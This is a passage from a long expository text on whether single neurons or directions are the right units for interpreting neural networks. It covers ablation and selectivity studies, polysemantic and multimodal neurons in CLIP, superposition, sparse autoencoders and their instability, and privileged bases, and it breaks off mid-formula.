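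Bau and colleagues then tested the claim about random directions on a layer of 256 units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. They replaced the activities r with Qr, where Q is a random rotation, so each new "unit" was a weighted combination of all 256. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it and leave the network's answers unchanged. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, but it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as interpretable as units.

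The methods can disagree because they use different criteria. A person looking for a common property in a few images can accept any property, whereas Network Dissection counts only concepts on its list and requires the activity to be in the right part of the image. The methods also cover different parts of a unit's range. In a random direction across 256 units, a typical weight is about 1/16. If all the units vary equally and independently, a unit that responds to lamps contributes only about 1/256 of the variance, so lamps have little effect on most values along that direction. The highest values may still come from images that strongly activate a few units with large weights, and those images can look alike.

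The rotation test is the better evidence, and it counts against the claim that units are no different from random directions. It doesn't show that units are the best directions, because random directions are a weak baseline. Bau and colleagues themselves say that a concept often matches a combination of several units.

### Deleting selective units

A unit can match a concept without mattering to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested how much units matter by fixing their activation at zero and measuring how much worse the network performed. They compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity,

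(m − o) / (m + o),

where m is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most and o is its mean for all other classes. If the means are 6 and 2, the selectivity is 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories, it was −0.428, so deleting less selective units tended to do more harm. Morcos and colleagues found no sign that selective units mattered more in a larger network trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection used for AlexNet. They warned that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading. They linked their findings to the experiments on mixed selectivity, in which populations of unselective neurons carried information about a task.

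But class selectivity is only one kind of selectivity. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, where a unit that detects edges could help identify every class without being selective for any. Morcos and colleagues cautioned that they had not measured selectivity for features such as edges. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite another study in which deleting units strongly selective for one orientation did more damage than deleting weakly selective ones.

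Overall accuracy can also hide a large effect on individual classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that deleting one unit can severely impair recognition of a few classes, and that class selectivity predicts this damage reasonably well. With 1,000 equally common classes, a drop of 50 percentage points in one class's accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel that decrease.

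Deletion can also miss the importance of units that have backups, and it can't show whether a network had to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore controlled class selectivity during training by adding a term for it to the training loss. They found that networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and that it sometimes made them worse. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) calls the study of class selectivity in single neurons a possible "red herring". But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important early in training, so a trained network may not need selective units that helped it learn.

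### What counts as a detector?

The argument over what to call a grandmother cell soon had a counterpart in artificial networks. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures of selectivity to the same units in AlexNet. Their group included Jeffrey Bowers, who had defended grandmother cells in 2009. They used 721,536 images that the network had classified correctly, of which 1,241 showed Monarch butterflies. One unit in a late layer gave these results:

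| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Monarchs among the 60 images that excite the unit most | 59 of 60 (98%) |
| Class selectivity | 0.92 |
| Share of all Monarchs that are among those 60 images | 59 of 1,241 (5%) |
| Monarchs that leave the unit at zero | 72 of 1,241 (6%) |

Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top images showed the same kind of object, so this one qualifies easily. Its class selectivity is also high, with an average activation for Monarchs 24 times the average for other images. Neither number measures how many Monarchs the unit misses. None of the units that Gale and colleagues examined passed the strictest test, which requires every image of a class to activate the unit more than any image outside that class. They also examined the units that Network Dissection had rated the best bus detectors in three other networks, and none of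 these met even the 75% criterion.

Some of their numbers make the units look worse than they are. They report that over 99% of the images that activated the butterfly unit above its best threshold were not Monarchs, but Monarchs make up only 0.17% of all the images. A detector that accepted 95% of Monarchs and 5% of other images would accept about 1,200 Monarchs and 36,000 other images, so 97% of the images it accepted would not be Monarchs.

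These tests are also far stricter than any a neuroscientist could run. Suppose a unit responds to every picture of one person and to one in 1,000 unrelated pictures. With 80 unrelated pictures, about the number in the session with the Jennifer Aniston unit, it would have a 92% chance of responding to none of them. With the 720,000 or so other images in the AlexNet study, it would respond to about 720. Concept cells may look more selective than artificial units partly because they were tested on fewer pictures.

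Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector is a question of terminology. They suggest one reasonable standard, that at some threshold the unit responds to most images of the object and most of its responses are correct. As with concept cells, a measure based only on responses can't test Bowers's own definition of a grandmother cell, which depends on what the cell stands for.

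Bowers and other colleagues had found perfectly selective units in small recurrent networks, which process words one after another and keep some of them in memory. These units appeared when a network had to recall a series of words but not when it learned words one at a time. This may be because overlapping patterns for several words can produce the ambiguous combinations that Földiák called ghosts, which a local code avoids. That could explain the difference from AlexNet, which has to identify only one image at a time, but so could the recurrent networks' much smaller size.

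### Units with unrelated meanings

An imperfect butterfly detector seems to respond mainly to one thing, but some units respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers call these units polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites reports of them in vision networks from 2016 onwards, and a 2020 study of a small language model in which the neurons examined responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

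Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that the fundamental units of neural networks are features, which correspond to directions. They often found it most useful to study individual neurons, and after thousands of hours they believed most were understandable. But one neuron they described, in the vision network InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

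The researchers tested whether the neuron responds to a detail that cats and cars share, since headlights look a little like eyes. They generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. These images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than one shared detail.

Polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, make the connections in a network difficult to explain. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues called these neurons a major challenge for their approach. They suggested that networks spread features across neurons to fit in more features, and called this superposition.

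### The Halle Berry cell and CLIP

The closest artificial counterparts to concept cells came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined units in a late layer of the part of CLIP that processes images. One unit responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". The paper compared it with the Halle Berry cell, which had responded to photographs of the actress, a drawing of her and her written name. A face unit in InceptionV1, by contrast, responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

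They tested a unit for Donald Trump in more detail. He was the only person for whom they found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. They labelled about 650 images that activated the unit to different degrees. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence.

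Because of these associations, Goh and colleagues thought the term "grandmother neuron" did not fit, and preferred to compare the units to topics. But the associations may make the units more like real concept cells, in which Karkowski and colleagues later found similarly graded responses.

To estimate how common interpretable units were, the group examined a sample of 50:

| Type of unit | Number | Share | 95% confidence interval |
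|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 38 | 76% | 64% to 88% |
| Polysemantic | 9 | 18% | about 7% to 29% |
| Not yet interpretable | 3 | 6% | too few to estimate well |

Some polysemantic units responded to things with similar names, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip. The group also had the impression that units were more interpretable than random directions, which agrees with the rotation test, but they did not measure this.

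The figure of 76% depends on what counts as interpretable. Goh and colleagues judged each unit by generated images and by the pictures and words that activated it most, so a unit could count as interpretable even if its weaker responses were mixed. Gale and colleagues had asked volunteers whether images generated for units in AlexNet showed a common object, animal or place. Fewer than 5% of units in the two hidden layers tested got a yes from at least 80% of the volunteers. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the networks were different and a unit that responded to a texture or colour would have failed Gale's test.

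The comparison with the Halle Berry neuron shows that a network can learn to respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing without a hippocampus or any memories of its own. Such a response doesn't show by itself that a cell has a role in memory. CLIP's training plausibly explains the response, since a picture containing the word "spider" is likely to have a caption about spiders.

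The resemblance does not show that CLIP's units do the same job as concept cells. The Halle Berry cell was in a region that people need for forming memories, whereas CLIP processes each image separately and stores nothing about it. CLIP also sometimes treats a written name as the thing it names. When the researchers wrote "iPod" across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave a 95.5% probability that the picture showed an iPod. Both research groups had also searched many units and highlighted striking ones, and such examples can resemble each other even if the populations they come from do not.

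The evidence about how CLIP uses its units is also limited. A simple classifier that used an average of three units per category put the right answer among its top five guesses for 56.4% of ImageNet pictures. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would do so for 0.5%. A few units therefore carry a lot of information, but the researchers had built the classifier to read them.

CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with combinations of units, not with a unit for each person. Goh and colleagues found no Jennifer Aniston unit, only one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP could often recognize that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no unit for the city. They suspected that a direction or a more complicated structure carried the information.

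Later work found more polysemantic behaviour in CLIP than the sample of 50 had suggested. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* measured how neurons affect the model's output through later layers. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images but corresponded to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. The researchers used these shared associations to generate images that fool the model.

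## Superposition and dictionary latents, 2022 to 2026

In 2020, Olah's group had suggested that networks spread features across neurons to fit in more of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned this suggestion into a hypothesis they could test on small networks. On this hypothesis, a layer represents each feature as a direction, and its activity is the sum

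x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ,

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. If there are more features than units, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Superposition is the storage of more features than units at the price of some interference.

### Three features in two units

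Suppose three features share two units, A and B, along directions 120° apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

A feature's reading is the dot product of the activity and the feature's direction, with negative results replaced by zero. The dot product of any two of the directions is −0.5, so each active feature subtracts 0.5 from the readings of the other two.

| Active features | Activity of A and B | Readings | With negatives set to zero |
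|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly, two active together are each recovered at half strength, and three together cancel out. Both units are polysemantic. Unit A's activation rises for feature 1 and falls for features 2 and 3, while unit B's rises for feature 2 and falls for feature 3.

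Superposition is worthwhile only when features are sparse, so that they rarely coincide. If each of the three features is on with probability p, independently of the others, the triangle's expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a unit each and always guessing p for the third has an expected squared error of p − p². The triangle's error is smaller when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.01 it is about 65 times smaller, but at p = 0.5 it is more than twice as large.

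Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths into fewer units and then recover it. One network had five units for 20 features of decreasing importance. When the features were always active, it stored the five most important and dropped the rest, much as principal component analysis would. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Networks without the final step that sets negative values to zero never stored more features than they had units.

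When all the features were equally important, their directions often formed regular shapes such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their toy model, and thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not how much of it a language model has.

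Elhage and colleagues describe a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of a larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. On this view, something like Barlow's doctrine is true of the larger, imaginary network but not of the real one, so researchers would have to infer the imaginary neurons from the activity of the real ones.

### Mixed units without superposition

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer with two units represents two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both units respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. A researcher could rotate the axes to align each feature with its own axis, but no rotation can do this for three features in two units.

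Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe another cause. Suppose a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, is trained on four equally common kinds of text that never occur together. Each kind has a different correct next word. The training loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct word.

If the neuron fires for only one kind, the network gets that kind right and guesses among three words for the rest, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two kinds, even though there is no superposition.

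The group had hoped to build networks without polysemantic neurons by making neuron activity very sparse. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, individual neurons could still have several meanings. They concluded that changing the architecture would not produce language models with one meaning per neuron, and concentrated on analysing the activity of ordinary networks after training.

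### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are sparse and lie along directions, the task is to find a set of directions such that combining a few of them reconstructs each activity pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) equates this task with dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field had applied to photographs. For a language model, the input is the activity of the network's units while it processes one token (a word or piece of a word).

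A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, calculates how active each dictionary latent is:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ).

Here x is the list of the units' activities, eᵢ is a list of weights, cᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activity from the latents' directions dᵢ and a constant b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

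Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained both layers to minimize the average over many tokens of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity, as in the earlier model of the visual cortex. Multiplying by |dᵢ|, the length of the direction, stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ. Some later versions, known as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each token.

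Sparse autoencoders differ from classical sparse coding mainly in how they compute the coefficients. In Olshausen and Field's model, the coefficients for each image patch compete until they settle. A sparse autoencoder calculates them in a single pass, which takes much less computation but can't always find the sparsest solution.

The earlier example with two pixels and three dictionary elements shows why. The elements were d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the sparsest code for the input (3, 4) used only d₃. A latent for d₃ should be zero when the input contains only d₁ or only d₂, at any strength, so its encoder can't give either pixel a positive weight. But without a positive weight, the latent is also zero for (3, 4), so no choice of weights works.

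The problem is usually less severe than it looks in two dimensions, but it persists in larger networks. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that sparse autoencoders can't achieve the recovery that compressed sensing theory allows, and experiments in which more powerful encoders recovered more of the true code. They suggest that this weakness may explain why different autoencoders find different latents.

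Bricken and colleagues preferred sparse autoencoders to stronger algorithms partly because they need less compute, and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself can't use. Finding the sparsest code exactly is so hard in general that a language model surely doesn't do it. A sparse autoencoder's encoder resembles one of the network's own layers, so it should have roughly the same ability to read features. Neuroscientists face the same concern, since a decoder might recover information from neurons that the brain itself can't use.

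### From 512 neurons to 34 million latents

Bricken and colleagues analysed a very small transformer, the type of network used for language models. It had one layer of 512 neurons, and one of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The group trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activity patterns and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail.

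One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those that activated it. The share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. The butterfly unit in AlexNet had done far worse on a similar test, but Arabic script is easier to recognize than a species of butterfly, so using a latent instead of a neuron doesn't explain all of the difference.

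No single neuron matched the Arabic latent. Its direction had weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages. When the researchers subtracted the latent from the network's activity, the network became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also found a very similar latent (correlation 0.91) in a second network trained from a different random start. The researchers had chosen this latent and a few others because they were easy to test, so the result shows that such latents exist but doesn't show that most latents are as good.

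Anthropic's summary of the work, *Towards monosemanticity*, claims evidence for "better units of analysis than individual neurons". Templeton and colleagues then tested whether the method would work on a large model by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They used activity halfway through the model from the residual stream, which is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

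| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens | Latents that did fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The unexplained part, up to 35%, could be important to how the model works.

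The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. It resembles a concept cell in responding to both. It responded more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions, which fits the graded responses that Karkowski and colleagues found in the human brain.

The weaker responses also make the label questionable. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the text that activates the latent has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. This is consistent with the tests by Templeton and colleagues, who found that strong activations matched the label well. It matters to anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm, because they would have to choose how strong an activation should trigger it.

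Even a good dictionary wouldn't explain how features affect one another. In the triangle example, a later unit meant to read only feature 1 also receives −0.5 from features 2 and 3, although these connections serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a whole network rather than its response to one particular text.

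### Dictionaries that disagree

If latents are the network's own units, training a dictionary again from a different random start should produce roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and found that dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their latents across runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features it uses.

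Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early and fairly small OpenAI language model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents and kept 64 active per token, and the runs differed only in their starting weights. A latent counted as reappearing if another dictionary had a latent whose direction was within about 46° of its own (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). This is a loose match, but it is unlikely to happen by chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart.

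About 52% of latents were stable, which meant that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. The figures depend strongly on the type of autoencoder:

| Type of autoencoder | Average latents active | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| A learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
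| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the method that reconstructs activity best is also the least repeatable. More training doesn't eliminate the instability, since the share of unstable latents in TopK dictionaries levelled off at about 8%.

The unstable latents are numerous but matter less than the stable ones. They tend to respond to rare strings of characters, punctuation and capital letters, while stable latents more often respond to phrases and broader meanings. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

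Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many of the latents still scored well on an automatic test of whether they had a clear explanation, but very few were stable. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the network has learned.

### Shared subspaces

Two dictionaries can contain different directions but cover the same region of the activity space. For example, one might contain directions at 0° and 90° in a plane, and the other directions at 30° and 120°. They share no directions, but each pair can produce every point in the plane. The plane is then a better candidate for a unit than any one of the directions.

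Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this among the unstable latents. As a group, their directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and the group's main directions in one dictionary also accounted for much of the unstable group in another. This isn't conclusive, because even the unstable latents occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. But a classifier trained to identify unstable latents from their directions in one dictionary worked almost as well in others, which supports the idea of a shared region.

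Gerasimov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Eighty features pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly. For the other 20, they found different directions in different runs, and each direction had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The researchers caution that this shows one way unstable latents can arise, and that some in real models may have other causes.

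*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same pattern. When several latents are usually active together, an autoencoder may be able to replace them with other combinations with little increase in training loss. The starting weights and the form of the penalty then largely determine which directions it finds, but have less effect on the subspace they span.

Not every dictionary fits this pattern. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyses a model that predicts protein structure. On a scale from 0 to 1, subspaces for certain structural motifs overlapped by only 0.13 between runs, compared with 0.36 for groups of latents for single amino acids, matched in the same way. Subspaces are sometimes more stable than single latents, but they can also depend on the starting weights.

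### Larger dictionaries and combined latents

The size of the dictionary also changes what it contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) used two methods to test whether a single complete set of basic latents exists. The first, stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary, but others added new information that improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

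The second method trains another sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary. Many latents turned out to be combinations of simpler ones, which often resembled the latents of a smaller dictionary. Larger dictionaries therefore contain such combinations as well as features missing from smaller ones.

The penalty on activity helps explain why a dictionary may learn a single latent for a combination of features. Suppose "red" and "triangle" lie along perpendicular directions, and a red triangle activates each with strength 1. The total activity is 2, whereas a single "red triangle" latent along the diagonal needs a strength of only 1.41. If red triangles are common and the dictionary has enough latents, adding the combined one lowers the penalty without increasing the error. Barlow's argument that the brain represents its input with as few active neurons as possible similarly implies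 that common combinations should get their own neurons.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the activity alone doesn't determine which latents are right. A researcher can still prefer a small dictionary for broad topics and a large one for fine distinctions. But the results undermine the hope that a large enough dictionary would reveal the neurons of Elhage's imaginary network.

Dictionaries have also done poorly against simpler methods on some practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers that used a few latents, especially on types of data absent from training. A linear probe is a single direction fitted to labelled examples. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested latents in conditions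 that should have favoured them, such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes.

These comparisons favour the probe in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had examples of it. A dictionary could still help someone find features they hadn't thought of. The success of probes also supports part of the superposition hypothesis, because it shows that useful information often lies along directions, even if a dictionary doesn't contain the best ones.

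### Circles and curves

A subspace can have a structure that no list of separate directions describes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in circles. If day k has the position

(cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7)),

then moving two days ahead means turning through two-sevenths of a circle, whatever the starting day. The team gave models problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they changed the position on the circle inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the answers changed as one would expect if the models were using it to calculate.

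A dictionary can hide this structure. If the days are evenly spaced around the circle, the reading along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the other four days. A latent with a cut-off of 0.7 would respond only to Monday. Seven such latents would look like unrelated features, although they all represent days on the same circle and the calculation depends on their order.

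Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a curve of this kind in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains to determine whether the next word fits. It represents the count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Dictionary latents cover overlapping stretches of the curve, and the researchers compared the latents to place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

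The bends help the units that read the count. A weighted sum with a cut-off can separate high counts from low ones on a straight line, but to select only the middle counts it needs a suitably curved line, where a straight cut can separate one stretch from the rest. The curve and the latents are thus two descriptions of the same activity. The curve has the advantage of keeping the counts in order, as the loop of the head-direction system keeps an animal's headings in order.

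Curves may also explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries. Usha Bhalla and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, that a concept with several dimensions allows several equally valid sets of latents. Two dictionaries could therefore divide the same curve at different points.

These findings count against treating every feature as a single direction that is more or less active. They don't refute superposition as a whole, because a layer can still store many circles and curves in overlapping subspaces. Elhage and colleagues had allowed for features with more than one dimension, and Klindt and colleagues list properties, such as an object's pose, that probably need curved representations.

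### Back to the neurons

Neurons have one practical advantage over latents, which is that they are already part of the network. Two researchers who study the same network have the same neurons, with no second network to train and no reconstruction error. The main objection to using neurons was that an explanation would involve too many of them, each with several meanings.

Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested the first part of this objection in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). A circuit is a set of units and connections that carries out a particular task. About 100 neurons were enough to control how a language model made verbs agree with their subjects. Overall, neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoder latents. In another task, the model had to identify the state a city was in and then name that state's capital. The team found small sets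 of neurons for individual steps and changed the model's answer by altering their activity.

The result weakens the case for assuming that neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be useful, but it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text can belong to a small circuit for Korean, because its response to citations doesn't matter when the text is Korean. The circuits also use sets of neurons rather than one decisive cell. Hu and colleagues cite related evidence from David Bau's group, which altered a network's behaviour by changing interpretable units.

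Other researchers returned to training networks with neurons that are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set most of a network's weights to zero during training, so each neuron had only a few connections. Bricken's group had tried to make activity sparse, but one neuron could still serve several purposes. Limiting connections discourages this more directly, because a neuron with several unrelated meanings usually needs inputs and outputs for each.

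In one task, the network has to close a string in a piece of code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Across a range of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar training loss.

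So far, a sparse network has had to be larger than an ordinary one to match its ability, and the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing the clear circuits. The language models that people use have far more weights. The experiment shows that training can produce meaningful neurons, but it provides little evidence about neurons in networks not trained for this purpose.

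Neurons are a fixed set of units for describing one network, but most of them also fail to recur if a researcher retrains the whole network instead of only the dictionary. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2 that had started from different random weights and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts across them. *From Plato to Aristotle* notes that the share was smaller in the medium-sized GPT-2 than in the small one.

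## When a single unit is a special direction

The evidence about neurons in language models is mixed, so it would help to know whether anything in a network favours its units over other directions. One test is whether the network would work equally well, and as efficiently, if its activity lay along a different set of axes. If so, the units are an arbitrary choice; otherwise, they form what researchers call a privileged basis.

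### Rotating a layer

In an invented example, two units have activities (3, 4), and a unit in the next layer reads them with weights (1, 2), which gives 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating both lists by the same angle can turn the activities into (5, 0) and the weights into (2.2, 0.4). The reading is still 5 × 2.2 = 11. In general, if r is the list of activities, W is the table of the next layer's weights and Q is a rotation, then

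(WQᵀ)(Qr) = Wr,

where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. The next layer therefore receives the same numbers for every input. One common measure of cost stays the same too, since the squared activities add up to 25 before and after the rotation, and the squared weights to 5. A network with only these ingredients has rotational symmetry. Training could end at any of the rotated versions, and what a particular unit responds to would be an accident.

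Real neurons break this symmetry because a firing rate can't be negative. If the two units also produce the pattern (4, 0), the same rotation turns it into (2.4, −3.2), which no pair of neurons can produce. Energy use can also break the symmetry. If every spike uses the same amount of energy, the pattern (5, 0) uses less than (3, 4), because its firing rates add up to 5 instead of 7.

In artificial networks, single units are special directions mainly because a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, leaves (4, 0) unchanged. But if we first rotate (4, 0) to (2.4, −3.2), ReLU turns it into (2.4, 0), and rotating back gives (1.44, 1.92). This dependence on the axes probably explains why a random rotation removed most of the concept detectors in the Network Dissection experiment.

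Some units in a transformer are special directions and others are not. Each layer has a block of neurons, usually called MLP neurons (for "multilayer perceptron"). Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so its axis is special by construction. The residual stream has no such function, and layers read from it and add to it through tables of weights. One could therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust the tables to match without changing the model's output.

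The residual stream isn't perfectly symmetric. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, cite arguments that a few operations act on separate coordinates. Training may also favour the coordinates, because Adam, a standard algorithm for updating weights, scales the update of each weight separately. Still, there is less reason to expect meaningful units in the residual stream than among MLP neurons. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet described the residual stream, whereas the later work on sparse circuits used MLP neurons. The success of neurons in that later work therefore doesn't show that the dictionaries were unnecessary for the residual stream.

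### A square and a diamond

Even when a network has special axes, a single unit can represent more than one thing. An example with two variables shows that the most efficient arrangement depends on the data.

Suppose a brain keeps track of two quantities, x and y, each running from −1 to 1, and two units carry them. Each unit's activity is a weighted sum of x and y plus an offset, which works like a baseline firing rate and is just large enough to keep the activity from falling below zero. The penalty is the average of the sum of the two squared activities.

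With one variable per unit, the activities are x + 1 and y + 1. With a 45° mixture, they are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, each plus an offset that keeps it from going negative. If every combination of x and y is equally likely, the data fill a square. Each mixture then falls to −√2 at one corner, so each mixed unit needs an offset of √2. If the data instead evenly fill the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1, x and y are never extreme at the same time, and an offset of 1/√2 is enough.

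| | Square | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Average of x² + y² | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Squared offsets, one variable per unit | 2 | 2 |
| Squared offsets, 45° mixture | 4 | 1 |
| Total cost, one variable per unit | 8/3 | 7/3 |
| Total cost, 45° mixture | 14/3 | 4/3 |

The average of x² + y² is the same along any pair of perpendicular axes, so only the offsets change the total. For the square, the total is much lower with one variable per unit, and for the diamond it is much lower with the mixture. The two variables are uncorrelated in both shapes, so correlation does not explain the result.

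In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when the most efficient code gives each unit one variable, for any set of data. For two uncorrelated variables that both run from −1 to 1, it does so if a rubber band stretched around all the data points would enclose a circle of radius 1. If part of the circle sticks out, at least some units should mix the variables. A square encloses the circle, but the diamond does not, because its sides pass within 0.71 of the centre. One could trim the square's four corners equally, by up to 17% of its area in total, before mixing became more efficient.

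Rare events can therefore matter more than typical ones. In one of the group's data sets, removing a single point changed the best code from separate units to mixed ones. If all the extreme combinations occur, separate units remain the most efficient code even when the variables are correlated.

### What the theorems cover

Dorrell and colleagues were extending a result from Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, which had assumed that the variables were independent. Among all linear, non-negative codes with the same total variance, the least active ones have at most one variable per neuron. If every variable runs from −a to a, mixing adds

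a² Σ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|

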